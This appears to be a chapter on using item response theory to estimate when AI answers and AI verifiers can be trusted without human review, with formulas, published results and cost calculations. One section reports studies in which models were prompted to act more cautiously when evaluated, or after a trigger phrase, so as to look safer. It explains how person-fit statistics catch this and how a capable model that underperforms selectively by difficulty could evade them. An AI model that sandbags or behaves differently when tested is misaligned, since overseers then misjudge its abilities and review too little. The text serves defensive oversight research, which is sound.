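| Difficulty (one-parameter model) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Guessing (three-parameter model) | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | about 0.10 | about 0.10 |

Difficulty carries over best, but a correlation of 0.5 means the order of difficulty in one language accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in another. The correlation is higher between related languages, at 0.72 for German and Russian on MGSM, compared with only 0.19 for French and Telugu. Difficulty also carries over better in science and medicine than in the other fields of Global MMLU.

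Discrimination hardly carries over from one language to another. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since a panel of a hundred models gives imprecise estimates of discrimination. But Dhar and colleagues also fitted each half of the panel separately and report that the two fits agree strongly within each language, so noise is unlikely to explain all of it. An overseer who uses discriminations estimated in English will therefore put the edge of the competence region in the wrong place for other languages.

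A language may be harder for all the models, which would lower every success rate without changing the order of difficulty. To allow for this, Dhar and colleagues aligned each language's scale with English, using the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks. They then tested whether the remaining items had shifted. On average, 48.3% had shifted on MGSM and 31.8% on Global MMLU. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63%.

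The average shift, up or down, was 1.14 units of difficulty on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU. With panels of this size, estimation error would account for only about 0.3 of that. Dhar and colleagues calculate that the shifts change the chance of success by about 22 percentage points on average, and by about 38 points for items that failed the test. A model that answers an item correctly 90% of the time in English could therefore get it right only about half the time in Swahili.

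Larger models may be less affected by translation, so these figures may be too pessimistic for current systems. But an overseer who starts using a model in a new language should still mark a sample of its answers there before relying on English estimates, and should do the same after other changes, such as a new system prompt. When data are scarce, a one-parameter item response model is safer than one with more parameters. Dhar and colleagues used both kinds to select Global MMLU items in one language, then tested how well those items preserved the ranking of new AI models in another. Items selected with the one-parameter model did better (0.88) than those selected with the richer models (0.78 and 0.73).

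### Answer patterns that don't fit the ability

So far, the problem has been in the items or the conditions. Person-fit statistics look for a problem in the test-taker's own answers. They compare the likelihood of a model's pattern of right and wrong answers with the likelihood that its estimated ability predicts. The most popular is l_z:

l_z = Σ(X − P) ln(P / (1 − P)) / √(ΣP(1 − P)[ln(P / (1 − P))]²)

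X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, P is the predicted probability of a right answer, and the sums run over the items. The numerator is the log-likelihood of the answers minus its expected value, and the denominator is its standard deviation. A strongly negative l_z means the pattern of answers is unlikely for a model of that ability.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten easy items and a 10% chance of passing each of ten hard ones. If it passes nine easy items and one hard one, it has ten right answers and an l_z of 0. Another model that passes seven easy items and three hard ones also has ten right answers, so its estimated ability under the Rasch model is the same, but its l_z is −3.0 because that pattern of answers is very unlikely at that ability.

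If the true ability were known, l_z would roughly follow a standard normal distribution. But the analyst has to estimate ability from the same answers, which makes l_z vary less, so a test that uses the normal cut-offs catches too few unusual patterns. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (Sinharay, 2026) derives a simple form of Tom Snijders's 2001 correction, which subtracts the part of the variance that the estimated ability absorbs. A person-fit test needs items of varied difficulty, because if all the items are equally hard, the number of right answers determines both the estimated ability and l_z, and the subtraction leaves no variance.

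A low l_z has many possible causes. A model may be strong in one subject and weak in another, have been trained on some of the hard questions, or favour a particular answer format. Wrong answer keys on easy items can also lower it. A low value is a reason to look more closely at a set of answers, but it doesn't establish a motive.

### Models told to behave differently in a test

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in an evaluation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether l_z can detect a related behaviour on 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, where refusing counts as success. They used system prompts that told a model it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Depending on the run, this instruction applied to every request, only to the category of harm where the model normally did worst, or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

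These models refused more than usual, which made them look safer than they were. They weren't failing questions they could have answered. When a model was more cautious in only one category, it passed items there that it would normally fail, but still failed as usual in other categories. That pattern of passes and failures was improbable for any single level of ability.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the alarm level using 171 models without the special prompts. They flagged any run with an l_z below −0.87, the cut-off for the lowest tenth of that group. A standard normal distribution would have put the cut-off at −1.28, which fits the finding that uncorrected l_z varies too little. The table shows how many runs they flagged with each style of prompt.

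| Where the model was told to be cautious | Plain instruction | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its weakest category of harm | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| After a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every request | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

The test caught at least 80% of the selective cases with every style of prompt, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. But there were few runs, and eight detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

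The false alarms also matter when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 behave this way, and the test detects 9 of them but also flags 99 of the other 990. Only one flagged model in 12 will be a real case. An auditor can use the test to decide which models to examine further, but not to accuse a model.

The test mostly missed models that were cautious on every request. If a model's log-odds shift across all items as they would after a single rise in ability, its answers look exactly like those of an ordinary model with that higher ability. To notice the change, the auditor needs an earlier estimate of the model's ability. Uniform caution raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units, while selective caution raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35. Retesting with 40 items and comparing the result with the earlier estimate caught 84% of the uniform cases. Together, the two tests caught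 94% to 97% of the runs in each group, but their combined false-alarm rate must be at least 10% because either test can raise an alarm.

Ability can also change because a provider has replaced the model behind an unchanged name. To detect this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compare answers to individual items with stored answers from the same service. They correctly matched 13 of 14 distinct models. One service's answers differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of the TruthfulQA items, which they take as evidence of a change. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because repeated collections from the same service typically differed on 25% of the items in that benchmark. The typical difference on Do-Not-Answer was only 2.8%, so a comparison there would be more convincing.

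### Models that hold back by their own choice

The results for prompted models show that a simple instruction to behave differently on part of a test often leaves a visible pattern. They are much weaker evidence about models that decide for themselves to underperform. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites earlier work in which some frontier models underperformed strategically as part of wider scheming. It also shows that prompted underperformance can be crude. When researchers told Llama-3-8B to do badly on multiple-choice questions, its answers, which had been spread almost evenly across option positions, clustered on particular ones.

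A more capable model could avoid both kinds of trace by answering the questions it finds easy and failing the ones it finds hard, which would make it look like an honest but weaker model. In the 20-item example, a model that passed all ten easy items and failed all ten hard ones would have an l_z of +1.5, so the test would not flag it. The model would need only a rough idea of which questions other models find hard, and its own uncertainty might provide that.

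An earlier ability estimate helps only if the model was behaving normally when it was tested. If a model has held back in every test since its release, the auditor has no reliable estimate to compare with and would need evidence from outside the tests, such as the model's performance on real work or after further training designed to bring out its abilities.

The effect of deception on oversight depends on its direction. A model that hides its competence on ordinary tasks wastes reviewers' time, because the overseer sends them answers that were probably right. The deception is more dangerous if the hidden ability is itself harmful and the overseer concludes that the model lacks it. A model that behaves more safely in tests than in use, as the HarmBench prompts made models do, leads the overseer to review too little. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that models trained to hold back may be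 harder to catch than the prompted ones they tested. Running the same tests on trained models would show whether person-fit can detect deception produced by more than a simple instruction.

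## Measuring the competence of the verifier

So far, the test-taker has been the AI model that answers the question. An overseer who relies on a verifier needs the same kind of estimate for the verifier's verdicts. The response models still apply if the verifier is the test-taker and each item is a question paired with a candidate answer. The verifier succeeds on an item when it accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one. A new answer to an old question is a new item, and it may be much harder to judge than earlier answers.

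### Ability and leniency

If 90% of answers are correct, a verifier that accepts every answer is 90% accurate but never catches an error. An overseer therefore has to know both the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts (the true positive rate) and the share of wrong answers that it rejects (the true negative rate).

One ability can't describe both rates, because leniency raises the first and lowers the second. A simple extension of the Rasch model gives each verifier a leniency, λ (lambda), as well as an ability. The log-odds of a right verdict are then

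θ + λ − b, if the candidate answer is correct, and

θ − λ − b, if it is wrong.

If we set the average difficulty to 0 for both kinds of item, θ is half the sum of the two log-odds and λ is half their difference. This choice is a convention, because adding a constant to every verifier's leniency has the same effect as making all correct answers easier to accept and all wrong answers harder to reject. We can therefore estimate from the data only how lenient the verifiers are relative to one another.

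*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides data on both rates for 29 verifiers. The verifiers were tested on 1,860 steps from 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking these steps. For each verifier, the paper reports the ordinary mean and the harmonic mean of the two rates, which determine the two values but not which rate is which. The table takes the higher value as the acceptance rate, because the paper finds that verifiers tend to accept too much.

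| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Ability θ | Leniency λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 78.7% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, have almost the same ability, but Claude misses far more errors because it is more lenient. Which is more accurate depends on the share of steps that are correct. On these steps, 58% of which are correct, gpt-oss is right 81% of the time and Claude 75%. If 95% of the steps were correct, Claude would be right 95% of the time and gpt-oss 93%. A Rasch model with one ability per verifier would therefore rank the same two verifiers differently on the two sets of steps.

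The weaker verifiers in *Hard2Verify* generally accepted nearly every step. GPT-4.1 had an overall accuracy of 63%, but a verifier that accepted every step would have scored 58%.

### Seventeen graders of science answers

*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* applies the Rasch model directly to graders. Seventeen open-weight models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, graded students' short answers from the datasets SciEntsBank, which covers many science topics, and Beetle, which covers basic electricity and electronics. Each grader saw the question, a reference answer and the student's answer, and chose one of five labels: correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant or outside the domain. A grader succeeded on an answer if its label matched the experts' label.

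Many student answers share a question, so a grader's results on them may violate local independence. The researchers therefore added a term u for each pair of grader and question, so the log-odds of success are θ − b + u. A grader that misunderstands one question can then do badly on all the answers to that question without greatly lowering its estimated ability.

To test stability, they split the student answers into two random halves and estimated each grader's ability from each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.996 on SciEntsBank and 0.994 on Beetle. They then split the graders into halves and estimated the difficulty of every answer from each. These estimates correlated at only 0.79 on both datasets, because each relied on just eight or nine verdicts. With two full panels of 17, the correlation would be about 0.88 by the usual correction for test length. But 16 of the 17 graders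 share a model family with at least two others, so the correlation might be lower for panels of unrelated models.

The ability estimates are precise, but they apply only to the dataset that produced them. The 17 published abilities correlate at about 0.60 between SciEntsBank and Beetle. OpenChat-3.5 is eighth on one dataset and first on the other, and the smallest Qwen model is last on SciEntsBank and eighth on Beetle. Estimation error is far too small to explain these changes, so an overseer who measured graders on one science course could easily choose the wrong grader for another.

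The researchers also sorted the student answers into fifths by estimated difficulty, and accuracy fell steadily from the easiest fifth to the hardest. In the hardest fifth of SciEntsBank, Gemma-3-12B was right 16.6% of the time, Phi-3-medium 5.8% and Llama-3.1-8B 2.1%, all below the 20% expected from choosing among the five labels at random.

Part of this collapse comes from the sorting itself, because the hardest answers are defined as the ones these same graders most often got wrong. Suppose all the answers were equally hard and each of 17 graders had an independent 40% chance of grading each one correctly, which is about their average on SciEntsBank. Sorting the answers by the number of correct grades would still produce an easiest fifth with 57% accuracy and a hardest fifth with 24%, purely by luck.

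The real decline is steeper than that, and the correlation of 0.79 shows that graders do tend to struggle with the same answers. A fairer measure would sort the answers by the errors of one half of the panel and report the accuracy of the other half. Likewise, when an overseer wants to know how a verifier performs on "hard" items, somebody other than that verifier should decide which items are hard.

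The graders made systematic mistakes on hard answers. They increasingly chose "partially correct" for answers of every other kind, and they often marked partially correct answers as correct. The Rasch model counts these mistakes as the same kind of failure, so it can't separate able graders from lenient ones.

The text of an answer partly predicts how hard it is to grade. Answers that clearly followed from the reference answer were easier to grade, with correlations of −0.30 and −0.26 between difficulty and a measure of logical support. Answers unlike those of other students were harder. Each feature accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in difficulty, and answer length accounts for almost none.

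### Ratings without an answer key

Many judges give ratings, such as 1 to 5 for the clarity of a summary, and there is no key that says which rating is right. The many-facet Rasch model deals with this by treating the quality of the text as the unknown to be measured. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to human raters. The log-odds that a rater gives a text the score k, as opposed to k − 1, are

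q − d − s − t_k,

where

- q is the quality of the text;
- d is how hard it is to score well on this criterion, for example factual accuracy;
- s is the rater's severity;
- t_k is the threshold between scores k − 1 and k for that rater.

(Papers on judges usually write θ for the quality of the text, so in them θ is not the judge's ability.)

A more severe rater tends to give lower scores to the same work. Suppose two raters differ by one unit of severity and the model's other terms sum to the midpoint between their severities. When the choice is between two adjacent scores, the lenient rater gives the higher one 62% of the time and the severe rater 38%. A rater whose thresholds lie far apart seldom uses the extreme scores, because the middle scores cover a wide range of quality.

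An analyst can separate a rater's severity from a system's quality only if the raters' assignments overlap. If one person rates only system A's summaries and another only system B's, a low score for B could mean a poor system or a harsh rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analyzed 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters gave to summaries from 19 sources, including AI systems and human writers. Three raters were consistently lenient and three mostly severe. One rater stood out for being severe and also keeping to the middle of the scale.

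Rater severity only partly explains why the adjustment changed the order of the summarisation systems. One system trained on human feedback overtook a system trained on reference summaries when the researchers replaced average ratings with a response model that ignored raters. Adding raters to the model changed the ranking further. The researchers fitted each system separately because a joint model could not be estimated, so comparisons between systems depend on how each fit sets its zero point.

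The human verdicts used to test a verifier have their own errors. If the people who gave those verdicts were unusually severe, an accurate verifier will look lenient.

The many-facet Rasch model assumes that every rater responds equally strongly to quality. The graded response model drops this assumption by giving each source of ratings a discrimination a:

P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(q − b_k))).

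A judge whose scores hardly depend on quality has low discrimination (*a*). In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) used this model to test seven AI judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. They gave each judge the same instructions in four versions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They estimated discrimination and thresholds separately for each version, but used a single quality estimate for each text across all four.

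They then tested each judge against two limits. Its marginal reliability, the share of variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error, had to be at least 0.7. The spread of quality among texts with the same score could have a relative variation of at most 0.10 across versions of the instructions. None of the seven judges met both limits on every criterion.

Reliability is weak evidence of accuracy, as the image judges show. When rating AI-generated or AI-edited images, they had reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, higher than on most text tasks, but their scores had almost no correlation with people's scores. On text, the correlation was 0.2 to 0.5. Choi and colleagues describe reliability as the share of variation that reflects true differences in quality. But the estimates come from one judge scoring the same item four times, so a consistent bias also counts as quality. For example,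 a judge that always preferred longer texts could have a reliability near 1.

Their comparison with people has a similar gap. One of their measures is the distance between the distribution of the judge's quality estimates and the distribution of human ratings. A judge that matched the human distribution exactly but gave the scores to the wrong texts would have a distance of zero.

The method is more useful for finding judges that react to trivial changes in wording. When GPT-4o rated naturalness on a dialogue test, its variation between versions fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with more detailed instructions, and to 0.01 when it also had to reason step by step. But step-by-step reasoning raised the variation of the smaller GPT-4o-mini from 0.21 to 0.47.

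### Cases that are hard for people and for models

If people and model judges had trouble with the same cases, an overseer could use disagreement among people to find where a model judge needs help. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the difficult cases were the same, using 1,600 summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 small open-weight models rated each summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

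They fitted one many-facet Rasch model to the people's ratings and another to the AI models' ratings. For each summary and criterion, they averaged the absolute differences between the ratings and the values the Rasch model predicted. They call this average "residual hardness". A high value means that the ratings remain erratic after accounting for summary quality, rater severity and criterion strictness.

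The two panels agreed moderately about quality, with a correlation of 0.37, but hardly at all about which cases were hard. Across the 6,400 summary-criterion pairs, the correlation for hardness was 0.15, and the rank correlation was 0.09. When Cong and colleagues kept only the better judges (the three human experts and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters), the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the one for hardness stayed at 0.09.

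Some of this weakness must be noise, since an average over eight ratings, or three, is an imprecise measure of hardness. The measure can also count a case as hard when all the raters agree, because the response model gives each summary a single quality for all four criteria. If a summary reads well but contains a false claim, for example, every rater might give it 5 for coherence and 1 for consistency. The model would predict middling scores on both, so both cases would count as hard.

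The differences between criteria are more informative. Cong and colleagues counted a case as hard if its difficulty was above its panel's median. They found that 75% of the consistency ratings were hard for models and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. These small models seem particularly weak at checking a summary against its source, while people differ more over what makes a text coherent. An overseer could therefore send a person the factual checks first.

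Predicting individual cases is harder. Cong and colleagues trained a classifier to find the 23% of cases that were easy for people and hard for models, using the words of the texts, their lengths, and counts of numbers and negations. Its AUC was 0.63 overall and ranged from 0.62 for coherence to 0.72 for relevance. If the scores of these cases and of the rest followed bell-shaped distributions of equal width, an AUC of 0.63 would mean that people who received the highest-scored fifth of all cases would get about 31% of these cases, compared with 20% under random selection.

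### Strong authors make errors that are harder to catch

A verifier's success also depends on which model wrote the candidate answer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then had each model judge answers from all 15 without reference answers. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

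Verifiers accepted more of the correct answers to easy questions, meaning those that most of the 15 models could solve. The rate at which they rejected wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty and depended mainly on which model wrote the answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

Zhou and colleagues offer an explanation for each pattern. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the candidate. On hard questions their own solution is more often wrong, which leads them to reject correct answers. An incorrect solution by the verifier appeared in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. Among the models that write the candidate solutions, weak ones contradict themselves and make arithmetic mistakes, which are easy to see, while strong ones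 more often reason consistently from a mistaken assumption.

The comparison of the models that wrote the answers used only questions that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the strong models' errors did not come from a harder set of questions. But a question with a wrong answer key would nearly always qualify, and a strong model's marked "error" on such a question may be the right answer, which a verifier should accept. Wrong answer keys can explain only part of the difference. If three in ten of Qwen3-32B's marked errors were correct and the verifier accepted all of them, it would still have rejected only 24% of the true errors.

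In log-odds, the fall from 68% to 17% is 2.3 units, so an overseer who estimated difficulties from Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers and then used the verifier on Qwen3-32B would underestimate the difficulty of the wrong answers by about that much on average. Out of 100 errors, the overseer would expect the verifier to miss 32, but the verifier would miss 83. Upgrading the model that writes the answers makes errors rarer, but the verifier misses a larger share of them, so a provider that upgrades the model and keeps the old test of the verifier will make the same underestimate.

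Using a verifier that is better at solving problems doesn't always improve verification. Averaged over all questions, verification ability rose almost linearly with solving ability. But on hard mathematics questions, the average of the two rates levelled off at about 65%, no matter how well the verifier could solve problems. On hard verbal reasoning questions, it was below the 50% expected from random guessing. A verifier's ability on questions of medium difficulty is therefore a poor guide to its ability on the hardest ones.

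### Verifiers and their own mistakes

Having a model check its own answers requires no second model, but it may then make mistakes as a verifier on the same questions it answered wrongly. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, studied this with six open-weight models that answer questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average.

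That figure alone doesn't show that models favour their own mistakes, because they may be lenient with every model's mistakes. Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six without telling it who had written them. Their statistical model resembles a many-facet model with one extra term. The log-odds of accepting a wrong answer are the verifier's leniency, plus how easily the author's errors pass, plus a bonus if the author and verifier are the same model.

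The bonus raised the odds of acceptance for all six, by factors of 2.32 to 8.53. At these factors, a verifier that would accept 60% of comparable errors from another author would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

The most likely reason is that the model makes the same mistake twice. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. In an item response model, this violates local independence between answering and checking. Once the model has misread a scan, its verdict on the answer is much more likely to be wrong than we would expect from its ability.

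They also tried a remedy called MirageCheck, which rechecks answers the verifier has accepted. The model produces a rival answer and names a visual detail that would distinguish the two. It then looks for that detail in a fresh session, without seeing either answer. The original answer stays accepted only if the observation supports it. Across the five datasets, the share of wrong answers accepted fell from 73% under ordinary checking to 40%.

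The published averages also imply that the share of correct answers the verifiers accepted fell from 84% to 62%. Their estimated ability rose only from about 0.33 to 0.46, while their leniency dropped from 1.32 to almost 0, so MirageCheck mostly made them stricter. An overseer may well want stricter verifiers where a missed error can harm a patient, but a stricter instruction or a different cut-off might achieve part of the added strictness more easily.

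*Hard2Verify* gives less clear evidence that verifiers are more likely to miss their own errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed its own wrong steps more often than those of GPT-5 or Claude, but GPT-5 also missed Gemini's most often. Gemini's errors may have been the hardest to see, which is why it matters that Jin and colleagues adjusted for the author in their analysis. All three verifiers caught the errors of Claude, the weakest author, most easily, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' findings.

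### Whether checking is easier than solving

People often justify using verifiers by saying that an answer is easier to check than to produce. For example, finding the two primes that make up a product can take years, but checking them takes only one multiplication. The results on medical images suggest that this advantage does not extend to scans, since checking an answer about a scan requires much the same reading of it as giving one.

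Pandit and colleagues found evidence that checking a solution is easier than producing one. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 verify their own solutions to the olympiad problems. On nearly all problems, each model correctly judged more of its solution's steps than it had got right. The researchers conclude that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

However, comparing the share of steps a model solves correctly with the share it verifies correctly is a weak test. If the model accepts all its own steps, the two shares are equal, because its verdicts are right only on the steps it solved correctly. The verified share becomes higher as soon as the model rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. Suppose a model gets 10 of 20 steps wrong and rejects only one of the wrong steps. It has solved 50% of the steps correctly and verified 55% correctly, but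 has missed nine of its ten errors.

A fairer comparison would measure how often a verifier can tell a sound solution from a flawed one on problems it can't solve itself. *Hard2Verify* also gives some reason to doubt that verifiers can do this. Their ranking roughly matched their ability to solve hard mathematics, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that verification may require some level of solving ability.

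Reasoning at length about each solution made gpt-oss-120B a better verifier, raising the harmonic mean of its two rates from 61 to 75. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over as many as 16 short verdicts was barely better than a single one, probably because the short verdicts shared the same mistakes.

### Knowing which claims a verifier can check

Some claims take no ability to verify because a few lines of code can settle them. Code can check whether a firm sent a notice within three days by comparing two dates, but deciding whether the notice was adequate requires judgement. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked whether AI models can tell claims that code can settle from claims that require judgement. This matters for an AI agent that must obey many outside rules, because somebody or something has to decide which checks to automate.

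Rhodes broke rules into 832 conditions and had four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) label each as checkable by a fixed procedure or as a matter of judgement. On clear cases the models agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 to 0.99, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance, agreement between pairs of models fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

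The disagreement fits a difference in severity, as defined in the many-facet model. GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 conditions checkable, and Llama called 145 checkable, including all but two of GPT-4o's. The two models seem to rank the conditions in much the same order but use different thresholds for calling one checkable. If each model had a fixed severity, an overseer could measure it once and correct for it.

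The models' relative severity changed. GPT-4o had been stricter than Llama, but on 73 conditions from the rules of an AI agent that handles credit, it called 62 checkable and Llama called 48. All four models also leaned towards calling matters of judgement checkable, which is the dangerous direction because a simple program then approves cases that nobody has assessed. GPT-4o did this for 71% of the conditions that needed judgement, Sonnet for 62%, Llama for 46% and Opus for 29%.

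Requiring the models to agree unanimously helps only if their errors are independent. On the regulations, 97% of the conditions that all four models called checkable were checkable. On the agent's rules, the figure was 83%, compared with 67% among all the conditions. If the models had erred independently at the four rates above, all four would have wrongly called one or two of the 24 conditions that needed judgement checkable, but they did so for seven.

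One source of shared error is a rule's wording. For example, a rule may forbid the agent from recording consent that the customer never gave. Because the record has a consent field, this can be mistaken for a rule that a simple lookup can check. The agent fills in that field itself, so a lookup would only show what the agent recorded.

These results are limited because a language model supplied most of the reference labels for the regulations, although agreement was similarly low on 53 financial rules that a person had sorted. Rhodes also asked about the type of a rule, not the accuracy of a verdict. A model might misjudge whether code can settle a condition and still estimate well how often its own verdicts are right.

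More detailed instructions increased agreement among the models but not their accuracy. On 71 regulatory conditions where a longer rubric turned disagreement into unanimity, the unanimous label was right 57.7% of the time, whereas labeling every condition "checkable" would have been right 74.6% of the time.

Rhodes therefore tried to test the checks. A language model writes a small program for each condition, and the overseer automates the condition only if the program passes several tests. The program must read data that the agent can't alter, its result must change when the relevant data change, and rewording the record without changing its meaning must not change the result. On the agent's rules, 20 conditions passed, of which 17 (85%) were checkable. Unanimity had admitted 41, of which 34 were checkable. The tests let through three mistakes instead of seven, but they left 32 of the 49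 checkable conditions to a judge, compared with 15 under unanimity.

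## Turning estimates into decisions about human review

Once an overseer has estimated how likely the model is to be right and how often the verifier errs, they still have to decide which answers a person should check. Suppose the verifier has accepted an answer. Let w be the probability that the answer is wrong anyway, C the cost of letting a wrong answer through, and R the cost of a review. If reviewers always find and correct errors, the overseer should send the answer to a person when

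w × C > R.

With C = 100 and R = 5, this means reviewing every accepted answer that has more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

### Combining the model and the verifier

The probability w depends on three quantities: the model's chance of success on the item, P; the share of correct answers the verifier accepts, s; and the share of wrong answers it accepts, f. By Bayes' rule,

w = (1 − P)f / ((1 − P)f + Ps).

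A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones has s = 0.9 and f = 0.3. If P = 0.9, then in every 100 answers it accepts 81 of the 90 correct ones and 3 of the 10 wrong ones, so w, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is 3.6%. Letting an accepted answer through has an expected cost of 3.6, which is less than the cost of a review, so the overseer should do that. If P = 0.8, the verifier accepts 72 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, w is 7.7%, and an accepted answer should go to a person. The break-even point is P = 0.86.

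If the verifier catches only 40% of errors on such items, w rises to 6.9% for the answer with P = 0.9, so that answer also needs review. The break-even value of P is then 0.93. An overseer therefore has to measure the verifier on similar items and on answers from the same model, since stronger models make errors that are harder to catch.

| Model's chance of success P | Accepted answer is wrong (verifier catches 70% of errors) | Accepted answer is wrong (verifier catches 40%) | Rejected answer is wrong (verifier catches 70%) |
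|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.7% | 14.3% | 63.6% |
| 0.90 | 3.6% | 6.9% | 43.8% |
| 0.95 | 1.7% | 3.4% | 26.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.6% |

By the same rule, an answer that the better verifier rejects should go to a person unless P is above 0.993. The verdict therefore changes the decision only when P is between 0.86 and 0.993. Below that range the overseer should review every answer, and above it they should accept every answer. At P = 0.9, reviewing only the rejected answers costs an average of 3.8 per answer, counting 16 reviews and 3 missed errors per hundred answers. Reviewing every answer costs 5, so running the verifier is worth up to 1.2 per answer.

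In the two-parameter response model, the condition for passing an accepted answer becomes

a(θ − b) ≥ ln((C − R) / R) − ln(s / f).

For the costs above, the first term on the right is 2.94, which is the margin the model would need without a verifier. Acceptance by the better verifier reduces the required margin by 1.10, to 1.85, while acceptance by the weaker one reduces it by only 0.41. The competence region where an overseer can leave accepted answers unread therefore depends on the costs and the verifier as well as the model.

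Reviewers also make mistakes. If an answer is still wrong with probability e after review, the review lowers the chance of error by only w − e, and the rule becomes (w − e) × C > R. With e = 3%, the accepted answer at P = 0.8 is no longer worth reviewing, because the review would reduce the expected loss by only 4.7.

### When the difficulty is uncertain

These cut-offs assume that the overseer knows P exactly. Suppose an item with a = 1 has an estimated difficulty 2.2 units below the model's ability, which gives an estimated P of 0.90 and w of 3.6% with the better verifier. An error of half a unit is typical with a small panel. If the item is really half a unit harder, w is 5.7% and the answer needs review. If it is half a unit easier, w is 2.2% and the answer doesn't. The overseer can't tell these cases apart because the estimate is the same in both.

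To minimise the expected cost, the overseer should apply the rule to P averaged over the likely errors in b. If those errors have a standard deviation of one unit, w rises to 4.9%, barely under the limit. If the standard deviation is two units, as it might be when the overseer has only the item's text to go on, the answer should go to a person. The margin of ability needed to pass an accepted answer is about 1.85 when the difficulty is known, 2.2 with a standard deviation of one, and 3.0 with a standard deviation of two. (This treats the verifier's error rates as fixed. If the verifier also does worse on harder items, the margin has to be larger.)

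Estimation errors will still put some answers on the wrong side of the cut-off. Suppose the difficulty estimates scatter around the true values with a standard deviation of one, and the overseer uses the simple margin of 1.85. About 23% of the accepted answers with a true P of 0.93 will then be reviewed unnecessarily, and about 23% of those with a true P of 0.75 will miss a review they need. Each unnecessary review costs 5 and prevents an expected loss of 2.4, while each missed review saves 5 but leaves an expected loss of 10. Mistakes closer to the cut-off cost less, because reviewing an answer there costs nearly the same as accepting it without review. Large errors in b, such as treating an unfamiliar kind of item as easy, cost the most.

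### Routers built on item response theory

Researchers have already used IRT to route queries, but to choose between AI models. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IRT-Router*, trained a router on the answers of 20 language models to questions from eight datasets. A multidimensional response model predicts each AI model's success from an embedding of the query and an embedding of a short text describing the AI model. The router then picks the AI model with the highest score,

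α × (predicted success) − β × (price),

where α and β add up to 1 and set how much quality matters relative to cost.

Routing queries among models is easier than oversight in one respect. A router compares models on the same query, so it may still choose the right one even if it underestimates the query's difficulty for all of them. An overseer who makes the same mistake may accept an answer that needed review.

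Song and colleagues tested the router on four datasets that were not in its training data: Chinese exam questions, common-sense questions, school mathematics and programming. With α = 0.8, the two versions of the router scored 87.1% and 87.4%, compared with 84.9% for always using GPT-4o. They cost about $0.15 for the whole test, while GPT-4o cost $5.30.

The comparison with GPT-4o overstates how much the router gains by judging individual queries. The router scored 80.7% on new questions from the eight familiar datasets. DeepSeek-Chat alone averaged 81% on the training questions from those datasets, at less than 3% of GPT-4o's price per output token, so always using DeepSeek-Chat might have done about as well. The router was also weak at predicting the performance of a model that was not in its training data. Its AUC for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 0.62, even on questions from the familiar datasets.

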